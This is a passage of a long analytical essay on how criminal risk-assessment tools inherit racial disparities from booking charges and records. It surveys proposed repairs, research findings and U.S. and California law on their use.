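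A shorter look-back period, which limits how far back a tool counts old offences, can narrow or widen the gap between groups' scores. In the earlier example of people who commit the same ambiguous offence three times, officials recorded a felony half the time in Group A and 40 per cent of the time in Group B. Suppose the tool now counts only the latest offence. If it gives one point per felony, the gap in average scores falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If it gives one point for having any felony, the gap rises from 9.1 to 10 points per hundred people, because most people in both groups already had the point under the longer period. If the felony rates were 5 and 4 per cent, the gap under this second scoring rule would instead fall from 2.7 to 1 point per hundred people. A developer would need to know how common felony records are before predicting the effect.

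Giving less weight to convictions that began with a police stop would target uneven policing more directly. Shaffer found that prior convictions predicted rearrest less strongly for Black defendants in North Carolina, which lends the idea some support. However, a criminal history normally lists the offence, not how police discovered it. A tool could instead go by the type of offence and give, say, half a point for drug possession and a full point for burglary. But it would then wrongly discount possession cases that began with a call from the public.

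### The accuracy cost of fairness

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that removing information from a risk-scoring tool, or limiting how it can score people, does not necessarily make its predictions worse.

One study used the COMPAS data that ProPublica published to compare Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics, including criminal history. It used three methods: reweighting the groups to make them alike, matching similar individuals, and a machine-learning technique called a causal forest. Black people's risk scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, depending on the method, and Hispanic people's were 5 to 9 per cent higher. The study also found that common statistical models trained on the data made its racial bias worse.

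Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then applied fairness constraints, which limit how far a model's predictions can differ between groups. They conclude that these constraints don't necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate. A constrained tool may predict rearrest less well, but rearrest is only a stand-in for reoffending.

In a hypothetical example, police rearrest 12 per cent of Group A and 18 per cent of Group B, and a fairness constraint gives both groups the same average score.

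| | Group A | Group B, if police arrest more readily | Group B, if people reoffend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Rearrest rate | 12% | 18% | 18% |

If police arrest Group B more readily, giving both groups equal scores makes the scores worse at predicting rearrest but better at predicting crime. If Group B reoffends more, it makes them worse at predicting both. The rearrest data are the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

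Critics of fairness constraints, including Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues in a 2017 paper, argue that the constraints somewhat reduce public safety. They reason that a court that can detain only a fixed number of people prevents the most crime by detaining those with the highest risk, whatever their race. A constraint that changes who is detained would then replace someone with a less dangerous person. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond that the critics are ranking people by their risk of arrest.

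That answer is strongest for minor offences such as drug use, where Corbett-Davies and Goel also think arrest data can mislead. It is weaker for violence. Fogliato and colleagues found that reported violent crimes led to arrest less often when the offender was Black, so correcting the outcome label could raise Black defendants' estimated risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. But the victim reports that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite are evidence of this for robbery, though they do not explain the difference.

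The method also doesn't support the claim that race causes the higher COMPAS scores. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the remaining gap must come from inputs that the comparison left out or measured badly, as with Pennsylvania's custody tool. Those inputs could reflect unfair treatment or real differences in risk.

Even if arrests measure crime perfectly, a developer may be able to reduce a model's racial gaps without losing accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues showing that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. If some have smaller racial gaps than others, the developer could choose one of those.

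### Scoring Black defendants as if they were white

Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, leave the official record as it is and adjust the data before the tool reads it. They used a random sample of 300,000 people whom courts in a large metropolitan area had released after arraignment, and tried to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime. In outline, the method works like this:

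1. Train the tool on white defendants only.
2. Change the Black defendants' inputs so that, as a group, they have the same mix of values as the white defendants' inputs. A technique called optimal transport finds the way to do this with the least total change.
3. Score the Black defendants by running their changed inputs through the tool.
4. Give each person a conformal prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that includes the true one at a chosen rate. When the data cannot separate an arrest from no arrest, the list contains both.

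Suppose the only input is the number of past convictions. Four Black defendants have 0, 2, 4 and 6, and four white defendants have 0, 1, 2 and 3. The method replaces each Black defendant's number with that of the white defendant of the same rank, so 6 becomes 3, 4 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 1. A Black defendant with four convictions then gets the same score as a white defendant with two. The full method adjusts all the inputs jointly, so that it also preserves the relationships between them in white defendants' records.

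The aim is for the tool to forecast an arrest for the same share of each group, which Berk and colleagues call prediction parity. A Black and a white defendant with identical records can now receive different scores, and Berk and colleagues acknowledge that some people will see this as unequal treatment. They reply that American law does not forbid every use of race to remedy unfairness, and that the change benefits Black defendants as a group without making white defendants as a group worse off.

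Other researchers, including Moritz Hardt and colleagues, criticise prediction parity because it ignores who goes on to be arrested. The method removes the entire gap in forecasts, whether it comes from uneven charging or differences in conduct. If part of the gap reflects conduct, the tool will underestimate the danger from some Black defendants. The resulting harm would fall on their victims, whom a comparison of defendants alone does not count.

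Berk and colleagues chose white defendants as the standard partly because they thought the public would accept it. Using Black defendants as the standard would also equalise the forecasts, but it would make white defendants worse off. Neither choice corrects errors in the standard. If the tool overestimates risk for white defendants, using them as the standard applies the same overestimate to Black defendants.

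### Regrading the offence

Legislators and voters can reduce the severity of a record for everyone by changing the law. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prisons After California's Justice Reforms* (Raphael, Bird and colleagues, 2026) covers five sets of reforms, including limits on sentence enhancements and wider parole release. A 2011 law known as realignment stopped the state from returning most people to prison for technical parole violations, which are breaches of parole conditions that don't involve a new crime. Proposition 36 of 2012 limited life sentences for a third felony that was neither serious nor violent. Proposition 47 of 2014 turned several low-level property and drug felonies into misdemeanours.

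From 2010 to 2024, the gap between Black and white imprisonment rates fell by 47 per cent. The gap between American Indian and white rates fell by 34 per cent, and the gap between Hispanic and white rates fell by 31 per cent. Raphael and colleagues found that each major reform had its largest effect on the groups with the highest imprisonment rates. Falling crime also contributed.

These are absolute gaps, which shrink when imprisonment falls by the same proportion for everyone. If a state imprisons 1,000 of every 100,000 Black residents and 200 of every 100,000 white residents, halving both rates cuts the gap from 800 to 400, but Black residents are still five times as likely to be in prison. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Justice System Disparities* was less favourable about realignment, finding that it significantly affected the number of people in custody but had less effect on racial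 disparity. Different measures of disparity may explain part of the disagreement.

A change in the law does not necessarily change a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment gives one new-arrest point for a past misdemeanour conviction and one for a past felony. If a person's only felony conviction is reclassified as a misdemeanour, the score drops by a point if they already have another misdemeanour and otherwise stays the same. North Carolina's sentencing formula would produce a lower score in both cases, because it gives two points for a low-level felony and one for a misdemeanour.

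Regrading an offence can change the booking charge, which most other repairs cannot do. Once possession of a small amount of a drug is a misdemeanour, an officer can no longer choose a felony version of that offence. Regrading doesn't help when the charge depends on ambiguous facts, so an officer could still book Hale's shove as theft or robbery.

California has since moved partly in the opposite direction. Another Proposition 36, which voters approved in November 2024, created two new "wobblers", offences that a prosecutor can charge as either a felony or a misdemeanour. According to *Year One of Prop 36* (Prunty, Lacoe and colleagues, 2026), one covers repeat drug possession, with treatment as an alternative to incarceration, and the other covers a different kind of repeat offending. Woods told Poggio that the measure lets prosecutors seek harsher punishment for theft on the basis of past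 convictions. A tool that scores both the current felony and those convictions would then count the same history twice.

Woods also said that 81 per cent of his office's clients facing such felonies were people of colour. Without the equivalent percentage for the office's other clients, this figure cannot show whether prosecutors were using the new charges unevenly.

California's Racial Justice Act also provides a way to remove an individual conviction. According to the Commission on State Mandates, a defendant can use county statistics to argue that prosecutors sought serious convictions more often against people of the defendant's race than against others in similar cases. If the court finds a violation, it must vacate the conviction and sentence. This can correct an old record, but only for a defendant who brings a claim and wins.

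### Leniency for everyone

Prosecutors can treat defendants less severely without any change in the law. Bowman, Lowrey-Kinberg and Gould (2026) studied two offices in different states where progressive prosecutors had replaced more traditional ones. According to the American Society of Criminology's press release on the study, *In Two U.S. State Prosecutors' Offices*, both offices dismissed more cases, downgraded more felonies and made more generous plea offers than before, and the changes were larger in the smaller office. The pandemic may explain some of the extra dismissals and downgrades.

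The offices applied the leniency evenly across racial and ethnic groups, but the caseloads they received from the police were already unequal. Suppose police bring serious charges against 50 of every 100 Black suspects and 40 of every 100 white suspects, and prosecutors downgrade a fifth of the serious charges in each group. That leaves 40 Black suspects and 32 white suspects facing serious charges. The gap has narrowed from 10 to 8, but Black suspects are still 25 per cent more likely to face a serious charge. If a risk score adds two points for such a charge, the gap in average scores falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

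Bowman and her co-authors suggest that prosecutors who want to go further may need to consider race and correct for the disparities they inherit, which is nearly the opposite of California's blind review.

### Which repair reaches which stage

| Repair | Booking charge | Prosecutor's decision | Existing record | How the tool scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's blind charging | No change | Hides race when deciding whether to charge | No change | No change |
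| Conviction charges instead of bookings | Ignores it | No change | No change | Changes the input |
| Shorter look-back | No change | No change | Ignores older entries | Changes the input |
| Less weight on police-stop priors | No change | No change | Discounts some entries | Changes the weight |
| Optimal transport | No change | No change | No change | Removes the gap in forecasts |
| Regrading offences | Removes some felony options | Removes some felony options | Changes only if the reform covers old convictions | Depends on the tool |
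| Racial Justice Act claim | No change | No change | Can remove a conviction | No change |
| General leniency | No change | Lowers severity for everyone | No change | No change |

Combining adjustments can address disparities at more stages, but it can also correct for the same disparity twice. In North Carolina, the prosecutor reduced Darius's felony to a misdemeanour while leaving Cody's in place. If prosecutors make such reductions because they distrust records from police stops, and a risk tool then gives less weight to convictions from those stops, Darius could benefit from both adjustments. Whether that overcorrects depends on how far the original records overstated what Black defendants had done, which the file doesn't show.

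## Whether these inputs can be legitimately used

Whether a county should pay for repairs like these depends partly on whether using unadjusted charges and convictions in risk scores wrongs anyone. Critics think it does. Their reasons include that booking charges are unproven and that criminal records in general have a racial history behind them. Supporters answer that records predict behaviour and that judges would rely on them anyway.

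### Points for an accusation

Critics argue that a pretrial tool should not add points for a robbery booking, because doing so treats the accusation as true. Under the presumption of innocence, they say, the state may not treat people as guilty until it has proved their guilt.

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Mayson weakens this argument by distinguishing judgements of blame from judgements of risk. A judgement of blame is a moral verdict on what someone chose to do and can justify punishment, while a judgement of risk estimates how likely an event is and cannot justify punishment by itself. Mayson cites the Supreme Court's statement in *In re Winship* (1970) that society "should not condemn a man for commission of a crime" while there is reasonable doubt about his guilt. An estimate of risk condemns nobody, so it may be able to draw on facts that no one has proved. The Court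 relied on a similar distinction in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) when it upheld a federal law that lets judges detain dangerous defendants before trial, reasoning that Congress meant the detention to protect the public rather than to punish.

This defence justifies adding points for a charge only to the extent that the charge is evidence of risk. Suppose that 35 per cent of people who committed the violent offence on their booking sheet would be arrested for another one if released, compared with 15 per cent of people who did not commit it. If 80 per cent of violent bookings are accurate, the average risk among everyone booked for violence is 31 per cent. If only 60 per cent are accurate, it is 27 per cent. A developer who uses real cases to set the number of points therefore allows for false charges, but only at their average rate. If false charges are more common against Black suspects,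 the tool overstates those suspects' risk.

In the San Francisco data, Black defendants and others lost their exclusions at similar rates when Lum and colleagues used conviction charges. The presumption of innocence is a stronger objection to the exclusions. They made an accusation decisive without any estimate of risk, so distinguishing blame from risk does not help to defend them.

### What makes two cases alike

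Another objection is that people who did the same thing should get the same score. Both versions of Hale shoved the same stranger, but one has more points because an officer wrote "robbery".

Mayson would answer that a prediction should treat people alike if they pose the same risk, regardless of their other traits. The objection still holds in Hale's case, because the officer's choice of word did not make him more dangerous. Mayson gives a similar example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests revealed little about a Black man's risk, though they were an unusual warning sign for a white man. A race-blind tool gives both men the same points, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's.

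Mayson reports that two developers, Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand, each found, in different data, that past misdemeanour convictions predicted serious arrests less well for people of colour. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its instrument for a similar reason, although this made the instrument less accurate overall. Mayson would prefer to let a tool give an arrest less weight for one group than for another, which would keep the useful information but require the tool to use race.

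Turning a charge into points may also give it more authority than it deserves. A judge who reads only the score, and not the police report, cannot see that the evidence of a struggle comes from one witness. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured how far scores influence judges in Virginia, where courts began using them in the early 2000s to sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies and sex offences. People convicted of nonviolent felonies whose scores fell just below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Judges locked them up 6 percentage points less often than people just above the cut-off and gave them sentences about 23 per cent shorter. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the recommendation itself must have made the difference. Judges still used their own discretion, following fewer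 than half of the recommendations for an alternative.

### Criminal history as a proxy for race

Bernard Harcourt objects to using any of the criminal record in risk scores, including undisputed convictions. Marquette Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010) quotes his central claim, that risk has collapsed into criminal history and that "prior criminal history has become a proxy for race". If so, releasing low-risk prisoners early will mostly benefit white prisoners. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), Harcourt concludes that risk tools will significantly worsen racial disparities even when reformers use them to reduce prison populations. He would instead reduce new admissions, which he thinks did more than long sentences to fill the prisons.

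In Skeem and Lowenkamp's data, criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did, which is evidence against calling it a "proxy" for race. But Harcourt's conclusion does not depend on that word. It requires only that Black prisoners have longer records on average, whatever the reason. Suppose a prison holds 500 Black and 500 white people, and a tool rates 30 per cent of the Black prisoners and 48 per cent of the white prisoners as low risk, which is close to what Hamilton found among Illinois defendants. If the state releases everyone rated low risk, 350 Black and 260 white prisoners remain, and the Black share of the prison rises from 50 to 57 per cent. But 150 Black people have also been released, so someone who cares most about the number of Black people in prison could support the policy that Harcourt opposes.

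His alternative has a similar difficulty. If judges use criminal records to decide whom to keep out of prison, the same disparity will affect prison admissions.

Harcourt (2015) grants that risk tools have a political advantage because they protect officials who release people, but he thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs it. Virginia provides some evidence of this advantage. The state designed its score for sex offences to allow longer sentences for high-risk people, yet average sentences for these offences fell after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges cover to be lenient, although they could not confirm this.

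### The case for using the record

Supporters of these inputs point out that people with longer records are, on average, more likely to reoffend, but predictions for individuals are weak. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending in Virginia. Their model could still sort many defendants into groups with higher and lower rates of reoffending.

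A record may also bear on desert, the punishment a person has earned. Someone who commits a second robbery after a conviction for the first arguably deserves a longer sentence. That argument can apply only to proven offences and only at sentencing. It also cannot justify a risk score, because the same fact can raise a person's risk and reduce the punishment they deserve. Youth adds points in almost every risk tool, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. In Virginia, judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences despite high scores.

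A more practical defence is that judges would see a robbery charge even if the score left it out. Mayson cites research suggesting that judges give the current charge too much weight when they predict behaviour, and giving the charge a published weight in the score might restrain them. But if a judge reads the score and then considers the charge again, the charge counts twice. Mayson warns that adding a tool to a judge's own assessment is likely to compound the racial effects of both.

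Mayson also argues that a written rule is easier to scrutinize than a judge's private reasoning. Lum and colleagues could rerun San Francisco's rules with different charges and see which recommendations changed, which no one can do with a judge. But an audit requires a published rule, and Pennsylvania's prisons keep theirs confidential. Even a complete audit cannot show whether a charge accurately describes what happened.

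### Prediction and the past

Mayson accepts much of the case against risk scores but rejects the usual remedies. Anyone who predicts behaviour, by formula or from experience, assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, accurate predictions of arrest risk will be higher for them on average. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror because both tools and judges project past inequality forward, though a tool reflects recorded data more precisely than a judge reflects anecdotes.

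Mayson argues that the right response depends on why past arrest rates differ. If police enforced the law unevenly, officials should predict some other event that they can measure fairly, and if there is none, the prediction cannot justify coercion. She does not think officials should predict "any arrest" just because it is easy to count. If people in one group really committed more of a certain crime, which she would attribute to poverty and segregation rather than to anything innate, no change to the tool can remove the gap without ignoring real offences. Most crime occurs within racial groups, so many victims of those ignored offences would be Black. She takes no position on which explanation fits violent crime.

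She therefore expects little from the three reforms that critics most often propose. Removing inputs that correlate with race would still leave the tool predicting an event that occurs at different rates across races. Equalising error rates may require different standards for different races. For example, a tool might have to rate white defendants as high risk if their chance of rearrest is at least 15 per cent, but Black defendants only if it is at least 25 per cent. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance would then be rated high risk only if he were white. Abolishing the tools would leave prediction to judges, whose disparities are harder to see and may be larger.

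Mayson would instead change what a high score leads to. Officials usually respond to risk with detention or monitoring, which adds to the disadvantages that produce crime. She would make support the default response and reserve restraint for people who pose an acute threat. If a high score brought opportunities, it would matter less that more Black people received one by mistake. She cites an estimate that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduce a city's murder rate by 9 per cent. She also suggests using risk assessment tools to find problems in the justice system. If misdemeanour convictions predict risk less well for Black people in a city, police there may have enforced minor laws too heavily in Black neighbourhoods.

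She argues against restraint partly by citing evidence that custody may increase offending in the long run. In Virginia, however, Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A county that replaced custody with support therefore could not assume that crime would stay the same, though the finding does not show that the reduction justified incarceration or that support would have worked less well.

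Mayson may also expect too little from repairing the inputs. San Francisco's exclusions predicted nothing, so prediction itself did not cause the racial gap they produced, and the city could have removed that gap by deleting a rule. An inflated robbery conviction differs from an unequal past because it misstates what happened. Mayson acknowledges this in her New Orleans example, where she would have the tool count the same arrests differently.

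### Eaglin's objection to both camps

In *Racializing Algorithms*, Jessica Eaglin divides legal scholars into those who would repair risk tools and those who would abolish them. In her view, both groups ask how the tools affect Black people but take for granted that race existed before the law acted on it. She draws on critical race theory, which holds that people create racial categories and rankings, partly through law. Borrowing an image from the novelist Toni Morrison, she compares these scholars to someone who watches goldfish without noticing the bowl.

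She identifies three assumptions that make risk tools seem like a natural reform:

1. Officials can never overcome their prejudices, so a tool must replace or guide their judgement. This makes racism look like a permanent condition instead of something that people do and could stop doing.
2. Tools cost society little. Because reformers present them as a remedy for racism, people pay less attention to what they cost the people they score.
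3. Race itself is fixed. When lawyers debate whether a tool may include race, they treat it as a settled trait, which makes the disadvantages that go with it seem natural too.

Eaglin offers no legal fix. A magistrate could not use her argument to decide what to do with a robbery booking, and comparing scores could not confirm or refute most of it. Part of the first assumption can be tested against evidence, however. The racial gap in North Carolina's charge reductions reversed within 25 years, so officials' behaviour can evidently change without a tool. Comparisons between a tool and today's judges should therefore not assume that judges will always act as they do now.

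### Tools compared with judges

Most arguments for risk tools still depend on that comparison. Virginia allows two versions of it, one at sentencing and one before trial.

Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores at sentencing by comparing defendants who became eligible for scores with defendants who did not, before and after the courts adopted them. Black defendants had substantially higher scores than white defendants, but the researchers found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly without the scores. They also seemed to use the scores less over time.

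Racial disparities grew in the courts where scores influenced decisions most. Higher scores for Black defendants explain part of the increase. The rest arose because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the disparity might still have increased slightly, but that estimate was not robust. The scores also did not clearly reduce reoffending, either statewide or in these courts.

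*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) compares judges with Virginia's pretrial tool, which uses the current charge and criminal history, in 1,990 cases from Prince William County between 2016 and 2019. In the table, a wrongful detention means the judge detained someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

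| | White | Black | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended detention | 7.0% | 19.1% | 12.1 points | 2.7 |
| Judge detained | 45.0% | 59.5% | 14.5 points | 1.3 |
| Estimated wrongful detention by judge | 39.7% | 51.4% | 11.7 points | 1.3 |

The tool almost never recommended detention for people who would have succeeded on release, according to the estimates, so any racial gap in these mistaken recommendations had to be very small. The judges' gap was nearly 12 points. This is the strongest result in the tool's favour, but it depends on the measure. The tool was 2.7 times as likely to recommend detention for Black defendants as for white ones, whereas judges were only 1.3 times as likely to detain Black defendants. Judges also detained four times as many people as the tool recommended detaining, so they had many more chances to detain someone who would have succeeded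 on release.

The estimates of wrongful detention are more fundamentally uncertain because the county's data did not record who later missed court or reoffended. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues therefore treated the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of whether a defendant would do either, and used a statistical model to infer how often each was wrong. If police overstated some charges, both the tool and the judge may have relied on the same error, which could then appear in the model as real risk.

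Neither study supports the idea that replacing judges' intuition with a score reliably reduces racial disparity, and there is little support in either for the view that removing the score would reduce it. In practice, judges decide how much weight to give a score, and for which defendants.

### Intent and the Constitution

Using a risk score that inherits racial disparities from charging and sentencing data is usually lawful under the federal Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection of the laws, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially uneven effect violates that guarantee only if someone intended to discriminate.

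*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how demanding this rule is in a criminal case. Topaz (2026) recounts the case in *Unlocking Justice overseas, the U.S. census, and a California law*. A Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After accounting for hundreds of other factors, the study found that a death sentence was more than four times as likely when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court ruled against McCleskey 5–4 because he had not shown that anyone in his own case had discriminated on purpose, and Georgia executed him in 1991.

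A defendant who challenged a risk score would face an extra obstacle. Even if an officer chose a robbery charge because of the suspect's race, the developer who set the charge's weight and the clerk who added the points may have had no such motive. Proving the officer's intent would help the defendant challenge the charge, but it would not show that the scoring rule is discriminatory.

The Constitution also limits remedies that use race. They must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method. Mayson's proposal to count arrests differently by race would have to pass this test, as would Berk and colleagues' method of scoring Black defendants as if they were white. A race-blind tool that inherits a disparity is therefore easier to defend under federal law than a race-conscious tool designed to remove it.

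Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to risk scores. He would instead ask whether a tool places a net burden on a racial minority over the long term, weighing the harm of detention, including harm to detainees' children, against any benefit from safer neighbourhoods. The Virginia courts that relied most on scores would probably fail this test, since racial disparities grew there without a clear reduction in reoffending. Few counties elsewhere have the estimates of prevented crimes and family harm needed to apply it.

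Defendants can also challenge the use of risk scores on due process grounds. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS score at sentencing, because the formula was secret, relied on group data and took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning to judges about the tool's limits, including that studies had raised questions about whether it rated too many minority defendants as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the required warning does not help a judge decide whether a particular charge was accurate.

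### Federal funding rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. For about half a century, Justice Department regulations under Title VI went further than the Constitution by barring recipients from using criteria or methods with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The department could therefore have questioned a funded court's charge-based override because of its results alone. After the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, private citizens could not sue to enforce the regulations.

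The Department of Justice (2025) repealed these provisions on 10 December 2025, following President Trump's April executive order. It now says that its Title VI regulations prohibit only intentional discrimination and that it will not pursue recipients over disparate impact. It argues that the old rules pushed recipients to consider race to balance their results, which could itself violate equal protection. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since changed its rules in the same way.

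The law firm Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* reports that the Justice Department repealed the rule without first inviting public comment. The firm also sees a tension between the repeal and July 2025 guidance in which the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal funds evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The repeal does not forbid a county to measure the racial effects of its risk tool, but it removes one federal reason to do so.

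### California's use of statistics

California has moved in the opposite direction. Its Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge convictions and sentences without proving intent, and the California Legislature's *AB 1071* (2025), which amended the Act, restates that lawmakers reject *McCleskey*. A defendant can win by showing two things about a charge:

1. Prosecutors charged the defendant with a more serious offence than people of other races who had engaged in similar conduct and were similarly situated.
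2. Prosecutors in that county more often sought or obtained convictions for more serious offences against people of the defendant's race.

The defendant must show that these claims are more likely true than not. Prosecutors can respond with race-neutral reasons for the difference, but a reason does not qualify if implicit or systemic bias influenced it. Statistical significance is relevant but not required. This helps defendants in counties with few cases, but raises the chance that a court will mistake random variation for bias.

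The Act addresses inherited disparity. A prosecutor may argue that a defendant faced a harsher charge because he had a longer record than the people he is being compared with. If the defence has evidence that racial profiling or biased policing may have affected that record, the court must consider it.

The narrower rule for sentences compares people convicted of the same offence, so it misses disparities in charging, the flaw that Starr and Rehavi found in sentencing research. A bill described in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1958* (2026) would instead compare people who engaged in similar conduct, and would explicitly cover plea negotiations and diversion.

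Courts have begun to decide how much evidence of racial disparity a defendant needs. Ankney reports in *California Court of Appeal* that the court in *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024) held that defendants are entitled to a hearing if they present both statistics on charging and examples of similar people of other races who faced lesser charges. In *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026), an unpublished ruling, the Court of Appeal accepted that statistics alone justified giving the defence access to more data. It added that plea bargaining can worsen disparities even if prosecutors do not mean to discriminate.

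Some claims have succeeded. The Santa Maria Sun reports that a judge granted relief to a defendant named Burgess, whose lawyers had used the district attorney's own data to show a disparity. The newspaper also quotes the reply that prosecutors usually have no information identifying the defendant's race when they make the initial filing decision. That would not rule out bias in later decisions or in the police report. The San Francisco Public Defender's *SFPD officers’ stop, use of force, and arrest of Black man* (2026) describes a case in which the defence used statistics, expert testimony, the officers' reports and body-camera footage to argue that implicit bias had tainted the stop and arrest.

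Only four disparity claims were litigated to completion in the Racial Justice Act's first five years, according to a statement in the California Legislature's *AB 1958* analysis, which attributes the low number to unclear procedures and difficulty obtaining data. A critic in the Daily Journal's *Public defenders say Racial Justice Act impacts go beyond motion wins* calls it "more than a little unrealistic" to expect lawyers and judges to evaluate complex data on disparities. In June 2026 the California Supreme Court issued its first four rulings on the Act. California Courts' *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) reports that the court overturned the death sentence of a Black man whom a prosecutor had compared to a "Bengal tiger". Two justices objected that the court had otherwise made violations harder to prove and allowed some "harmless" ones to stand.

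The Act applies to convictions and sentences and does not mention risk scores, so it offers no obvious way to challenge a score at a bail hearing. But it can change later scores by changing a defendant's record. If the only violation concerns the seriousness of the charge, the court may reduce the conviction to a lesser offence instead of vacating it. For Hale, reducing the conviction from felony robbery to misdemeanour theft would remove the points for a felony and a violent conviction, and a lighter sentence might also remove the point for incarceration.

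### Which charge, and for what purpose

These arguments justify different answers for different inputs. Using a conviction in a risk score is easier to justify than using a booking charge, because the defendant had a chance to contest the conviction. The difference is smaller if the defendant pleaded guilty to get out of jail. A booking charge may still deserve some weight when a decision cannot wait, provided that the score can be updated if the charge changes and no override lets the charge alone determine the decision.

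The consequences of a high score matter as much as the quality of the input. Suppose a defendant, Hale, has a 10 per cent chance of committing a violent offence before trial, but an inflated robbery booking raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The county values preventing such an offence at 100 units. Detention would prevent it entirely but cost Hale and the county 25 units. Help finding work would reduce the risk by 30 per cent of its level and cost 2 units.

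| Response | Cost | Expected benefit at 10% risk | Expected benefit at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help finding work | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Detention | 25 | 10 | 30 |

Help is worth offering to Hale on either estimate, so the inflated charge does no harm if the court responds with help, whereas detention is justified only on the wrong estimate. This is the strongest reason to prefer support, as Mayson does, but it assumes that the county has enough places for everyone and that Hale may refuse. If the court orders him to attend and he misses appointments, he may end up with a violation on his record.

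How an offence came to light also affects how much weight it should carry. A drug conviction that began with a police stop depends on whom officers chose to search, so it may reflect policing more than the person's conduct. A victim's report is usually better evidence that an offence happened, but not necessarily of how serious it was. If a victim reports being shoved during a theft, for example, an officer still has to decide whether the shove made it a robbery.
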